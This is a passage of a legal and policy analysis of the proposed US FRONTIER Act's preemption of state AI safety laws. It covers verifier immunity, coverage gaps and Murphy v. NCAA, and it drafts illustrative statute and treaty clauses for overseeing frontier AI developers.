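| Chatbot rules to protect minors | Uncertain | Stands | Probably stands |
| General tort law | Stands | Stands against developers, but mostly not against licensed verifiers | Unclear for verifiers |

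Weight security again shows why deployment is a poor boundary between federal and state powers. Under the June draft, a state could probably have required developers to guard a model's weights after deployment but not before. The July bill leaves direct security rules, such as a duty to encrypt weights, to the states because they are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. But a state could not make a developer hire an outside firm to check the encryption, because that would be an audit.

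The tort row depends on section 5. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier, and section 5 would protect these verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. If an approved model enabled a cyberattack that cost a bank $2 billion, the bank could not sue the verifier even if the verifier had lied. This immunity displaces state law as surely as section 9 does, but a legislator who read only section 9, "Relationship to State Laws", would miss it. Verifiers might refuse to enter the market without some protection, and the government could still revoke their licences.

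### Bullock's criticism of the June draft

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety introduced so far. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced too much state law.

His argument depends on the words "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. He reads them as narrower than "relating to", which appears in some federal laws, and broader than "expressly regulates", which appears in a 2003 law on unwanted email and displaces only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses,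 which only the federal government could do.

On this reading, a state could not avoid preemption by presenting a rule on training as a rule on sales. A court might treat a law that bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm as a law on development if developers could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks Idaho's chatbot law for children could be preempted for this reason. He is almost certain that the draft would displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. Colorado's notice duty falls mainly on companies that use AI, so that part of the law is more likely to survive than his list suggests.

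Saxena reports a shorter list from Trahan's office. Besides the three frontier laws, it includes a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another California law on marking AI-generated content. The difference between the two lists is evidence that the wording was too vague.

Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He expects models to become more dangerous in 2027–2029 and states to respond with laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The three-year ban would have covered those years. He would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting replace state duties on the same matters.

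The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that. In *What They're Saying*, a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock calls it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he says it still has flaws. His earlier verdict therefore does not apply to section 9, although that section has other problems.

### What counts as a "new" obligation

Section 9(b) says that states may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new substantive obligations. The bill does not say what the obligations must be newer than. There are at least three possible readings:

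- **New since the federal act.** States could keep enforcing laws they had already passed but could not add to them. California would keep its 15-day deadline for incident reports and could not shorten it.
- **Not already in the federal act.** States could enforce duties that match the federal ones but nothing stricter. Illinois could keep its audit only where the federal audit covered the same ground.
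- **Created by the state.** Any duty that a state law adds to what developers would otherwise owe would count as new, whatever its date. All three frontier laws would lose their main provisions.

The sponsors favour a result like that of the third reading. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, all of which already exist. But the summary is not law, and under the third reading the bill would mean almost the same without the word "new". The first reading fits ordinary English best, though the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which gives some support to the other two.

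Even under the first reading, Illinois's audit requirement would be hard to classify if Congress passed the bill in June 2027. The Illinois law would be almost a year old, but its audits would not start until January 2028. A court would have to decide whether a duty is new when a legislature passes it or when companies must first comply.

A developer that stopped following California's law could owe up to $1 million per violation if a court later adopted the first reading. If it kept following the law to be safe, it would not get the uniform rule the sponsors promised. Congress could avoid the dispute by replacing "new" with a date or by naming the statutes it wants to displace.

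### Where states must stop and no federal duty applies

The ban on state obligations would apply as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties would begin later.

| Federal duty | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Report published with each new frontier model | At enactment |
| Incident report within 72 hours | When the Commerce Department opens a reporting system, due within 180 days |
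| Safety framework and annual compliance audit | Up to a year after enactment |
| Continuous review by a licensed verifier | Up to a year after the department licenses a verifier able to take on the work |

If section 9(b) displaced California's law at once, a large developer could withdraw its safety framework and would not have to publish a replacement for a year. Verification could take much longer to begin, because the Commerce Department must write licensing rules for verifiers within 180 days but has no deadline for granting a licence. If it found no suitable applicant for three years, developers would not need a verifier during that time, and states could not require one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

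A second gap comes from how the bill measures a developer's size. California's heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill counts a frontier developer as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Both tests apply only to companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold.

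| Frontier developer | Large under California's SB 53? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million revenue a year, $0.8 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yes | No |
| $20 million revenue a year, $2 billion AI spending in 36 months | No | Yes |
| No revenue, $3 billion AI spending in 36 months | No | No |

The first developer's revenue of $1.8 billion over 36 months easily passes the federal revenue test, but its spending falls $200 million short of the spending test. California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and to send regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The federal bill would not require either of these, or an audit. If section 9(b) displaced the California duties, no government in the United States could require this developer to publish a framework.

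The developer would still have two important federal duties. It would have to report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California's 15 days, and publish a report with each new model. But that report has to include only the risk assessments done under the developer's framework, so a developer without a framework could have none to include.

The June draft would have covered this developer, because its threshold was $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill covers the second developer in the table but not the first. That change may be worthwhile if spending predicts danger better than revenue does, but Congress could cover both developers by defining a developer as large if it meets either test.

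The gap may also grow. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill tells the department to take account of advances in hardware and algorithms, which usually let developers train an equally capable model with less computing and money. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to develop in 2027 and an equally capable one costs $300 million in 2029. Even if the department concluded that the spending threshold was now too high, it could not lower it.

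Small models create a third gap. The bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, which limits how much power states lose over disclosure and audits. But the clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A start-up might train a protein-design model with far less computing than a frontier model needs, then discover that someone had stolen the weights. Federal law would not require a report, and section 9(b) might stop Massachusetts from requiring one. A court could read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI.

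The definition of a developer adds to this uncertainty because it includes any organisation that trains or owns a model for its own use, unless it is solely a deployer. A hospital that trains a model to read its scans is therefore a developer. A state law requiring hospitals to report failures of their AI safeguards might be displaced, but an ordinary duty to report injured patients would remain in force because it does not target AI developers.

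The list also displaces state requirements for outside testing but probably not state bans, which are stricter. A state law that prohibited the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons would not require disclosure, an audit or a report, so section 9(b) would probably not displace it. But the state could not require an outside test to find out which models give such help. The ban would still be subject to ordinary conflict preemption, and a developer could argue that it obstructs the federal standard, under which verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

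### The sponsors' case

The sponsors want one national standard that covers only the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends the spending test by arguing that smaller innovators should not face unnecessary federal rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers uniform safety standards to a "fifty-state patchwork".

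Bullock gives a better argument for federal duties than the objection to a patchwork of state laws. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set minimum methods and remove auditors that fail. He also reports that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal bill would let the department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

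The government may also need expertise before a crisis. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise because Congress had not given them powers designed for AI.

These are good reasons to create federal duties, but those duties do not require a ceiling. The Commerce Department could license auditors while Illinois kept its own audit law. The benefits also depend on who runs the department. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety. If the department wrote weak rules, states could compensate under a floor but not under a ceiling.

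The better defence of the ceiling is political. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for preemption, and Trahan accepted it in return for federal duties. A floor would take away most of what he gained. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but with 56 Senate seats they will still need some Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and President Trump can veto the bill. A pure floor may therefore be better law but less likely to pass. Either version will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

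### The limit in Murphy v. NCAA

Congress cannot displace state law by ordering state legislatures not to act. A 1992 federal statute prohibited states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey decided to allow it at casinos and racetracks, and sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the statute was unconstitutional because it dictated what a state legislature could and could not do. Congress may instead regulate companies and people directly, and its rules then override conflicting state law.

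The Court looks at what a federal provision does, not just how it is worded. The airline law of 1978 is also worded as a ban on state regulation. The justices accepted it in *Murphy* because in effect it gives airlines a right to set their own fares, subject only to federal rules.

A court would probably uphold Section 9(b) on the same reasoning. The clause addresses the states, but the rest of the bill regulates developers, so a court could read it as giving developers a right to face only federal duties in the three subjects. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 was more vulnerable because it included no federal safety duties to replace the state rules. Its supporters could still have compared it to the airline law and argued that it gave developers a right to develop AI free of state rules.

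*Murphy* therefore affects how Congress displaces state law more than whether it can. But it gives states an argument about the gaps in section 9. If Massachusetts required the protein company to report its stolen weights, the state could say that Congress had regulated only Massachusetts on that matter. The company would answer that a court must read the bill as a whole. A drafter can avoid this argument by displacing state duties only where a federal duty applies.

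### An illustrative clause for a statute

The following illustrative clause does not come from any bill. It assumes that the statute defines "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" elsewhere.

> 1. The agency may make rules for developers of frontier models on (a) tests for catastrophic capabilities, (b) the security of model weights, (c) the control of models that developers use internally, (d) incident reports, and (e) the format of safety documents and audit reports. It may raise or lower the threshold that defines a frontier model.
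> 2. Rules under (a) to (d) are floors. States may require more.
> 3. Rules under (e) are a ceiling. A state must accept a document in the federal format for every matter that the document covers.
> 4. A state duty yields only if paragraph 3 requires it or if a developer cannot comply with both the state and the federal duty. It yields only while the federal duty is in force for that developer.
> 5. Paragraph 3 expires after five years unless Congress renews it.
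> 6. The agency must grant a state a waiver from paragraph 3 unless it shows, within 90 days, that the state's format would add cost without improving safety. Other states may copy a format that has a waiver.
> 7. The agency may suspend a model for up to 45 days if it finds in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A state may suspend the model's use within its borders for up to 10 days while the agency decides.
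> 8. One federal court hears all disputes about paragraphs 3 and 4 and must rule within 60 days. The state duty stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Paragraph 1 lists the subjects where harm most clearly crosses state lines. It does not mention schools, hiring or policing. Central power does not depend on whether a model has been deployed, so the paragraph covers a company's internal agents as well as its public models, but not a hospital that trains a small model on its own records. The agency needs power to lower the threshold because training becomes cheaper. Lowering it would take little power from the states, since the main rules are minimum standards that states can exceed.

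Paragraphs 2 and 3 treat danger and duplication separately. Suppose Illinois wants auditors to check a developer's whistleblower channel and the federal audit does not cover it. Illinois would have to accept the federal report for everything else but could require a separate check of the channel. The developer would pay for one main audit and a short supplement instead of two full audits.

The drawback of this design is that one state could still demand six months of extra testing and delay a model's release across the country. A legislature worried about such rules could let the agency displace a particular state duty after finding that the duty's nationwide cost exceeded its total benefit. The procedure could be modeled on the conditions that the Dodd-Frank Act sets for displacing state banking laws. An agency hostile to state law might use the power freely, so a court would have to check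 the evidence closely.

Under paragraph 4, California's framework duty would remain in force until the federal one began, and would continue to apply to the developer with $0.8 billion in AI spending. The paragraph also makes *Murphy* easier to satisfy, because every displaced state duty has a federal counterpart that regulates the same company.

The expiry date in paragraph 5 applies only to the ceiling. In the June draft, the federal duties and the ban on state laws would have expired together, so a deadlock in Congress in the third year would have left the country with no federal duties and only the state laws that had survived the pause. Under the clause, a deadlock would end the uniform format but keep the minimum safety rules. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for renewal, giving legislators a chance to fix other faults.

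Waivers let states experiment with better reports. The agency must act within 90 days and prove its case, because the right to request a waiver would be of little use to a state that had to wait years for an answer. The copying rule comes from California's vehicle standards. California's cancelled waivers also show the limit of this approach, since an ordinary statute cannot prevent a later Congress from withdrawing a waiver.

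The emergency power is adapted from section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, which the Secretary can renew only on fresh findings. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Fable 5.

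States get their own emergency power, limited to ten days, in case the agency is slow or unwilling to act. That is long enough to bring a danger to national attention but too short to run a separate licensing system. The longer emergency power belongs at the centre because a state order would help little against a model that acts from servers outside the state.

Under paragraph 4, it rarely matters who decides which rule is stricter. If a state requires injuries to be reported within 3 days and the federal rule requires every loss of control to be reported within 15 days, a developer can meet both deadlines, so both rules stand and no court has to compare them. Trahan's revision, as Politico describes it, would need the comparison because it displaces less strict laws. Displacing them achieves little, since a developer that meets the stricter federal rule has usually met the laxer state rule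 too.

Courts would still have to decide whether a document covers a matter, or whether a developer cannot comply with both duties. Paragraph 8 gives these questions to a court rather than the agency, which would otherwise be judging laws that compete with its own rules. Using a single court also prevents conflicting decisions in different parts of the country. The 60-day limit matters because a long case would leave developers unsure what to do and could keep a state law suspended.

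### Certifying jurisdictions by treaty

A treaty cannot easily copy this clause, because no world agency could license auditors inside every country. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues instead proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and enforcement met them. Participating countries would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

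The proposal is modeled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. In these fields, international reviewers examine whether a government supervises its own companies properly, and other governments can restrict business with a country that does not. For AI, foreign inspectors would examine how the American government checks American developers, so the developers would not have to show them their model weights. Countries could also use different methods, provided they met the minimum standard.

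The weak point is enforcement within each country. A government can pass a good law and then enforce it leniently against a domestic AI company it favors. Reviewers would therefore need to see inspection records and a sample of test results, and governments may resist this almost as strongly as companies would resist direct inspection.

An illustrative treaty clause could read as follows:

> 1. Each party must require frontier developers in its territory to meet the annex's minimum rules on tests for catastrophic capabilities, weight security and the control of internal models.
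> 2. Each party must require those developers to notify a country's government within 72 hours if an incident affects that country.
> 3. A party may set stricter rules for models used in its territory, and exceeding the annex does not by itself breach any trade agreement between the parties. Each party must accept test results from certified jurisdictions for every matter those results cover.
> 4. An international body reviews each party's law and enforcement every two years and certifies those that meet the annex. The party under review has no vote.
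> 5. Parties may not admit frontier models from uncertified jurisdictions or export advanced AI chips to them. A party that fails a review has six months to correct the faults before these restrictions apply.
> 6. A party may block a model immediately if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It must give the other parties its reasons within three days.
> 7. Two-thirds of the parties may amend the annex. A party that does not apply an amendment must say so within 60 days, and the international body then reviews its certificate.

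The listed subjects match those in the statute, except that the notice in paragraph 2 goes directly to the affected country. Australia needed this kind of direct notice after the Medicare breach.

Paragraph 3 makes the annex a minimum standard that both importing countries and developers' home governments may exceed. Brazil could require American developers to pass a further test for biological risks, which a rule copied from the aviation treaty would not allow. It could not repeat a test that an American laboratory had already done properly. The sentence on trade agreements protects Brazil only against other parties to the treaty, so a country outside it could still complain at the WTO.

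The import ban in paragraph 5 would also raise trade problems, because it treats countries differently. The best precedent for defending it is an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body first found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, then in 2001 accepted a revised version that let other countries use comparable methods. A certificate that depends on comparable results is therefore more likely to be upheld than one that requires every country to adopt the same law. The treaty would need a similar path for countries that want to trade without joining.

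A ban works only if the members can bear the losses from enforcing it. If the United States lost its certificate, a country that imports all its frontier models would have to give them up or break the treaty. The threat of a ban is more credible against a small country that hosts one developer. Chip controls instead cost the exporting country sales, and only a few governments can impose them. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. The United States would have to give up sales like these to enforce the treaty against an uncertified China.

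Paragraph 6 leaves the emergency power with governments because an international vote could take longer than the emergency. The clause needs no waiver, since parties may already exceed the annex's requirements, and no expiry date, since it sets no ceiling that could become outdated. The minimum can become outdated, so paragraph 7 lets a large majority raise it without waiting for every member to ratify a new treaty.

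Federations would have to decide who carries out these promises. In the United States, Congress could pass the minimum rules under its commerce power. In Canada, signing a treaty does not give Parliament power over provincial subjects. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck down federal labour laws passed to implement international conventions. If Canada promised to secure model weights, it might therefore need a court ruling that the subject is a national concern, a federal criminal law or statutes in all ten provinces to keep the promise. The reviewers should judge national and state laws together, so that a federation can qualify through either or both.
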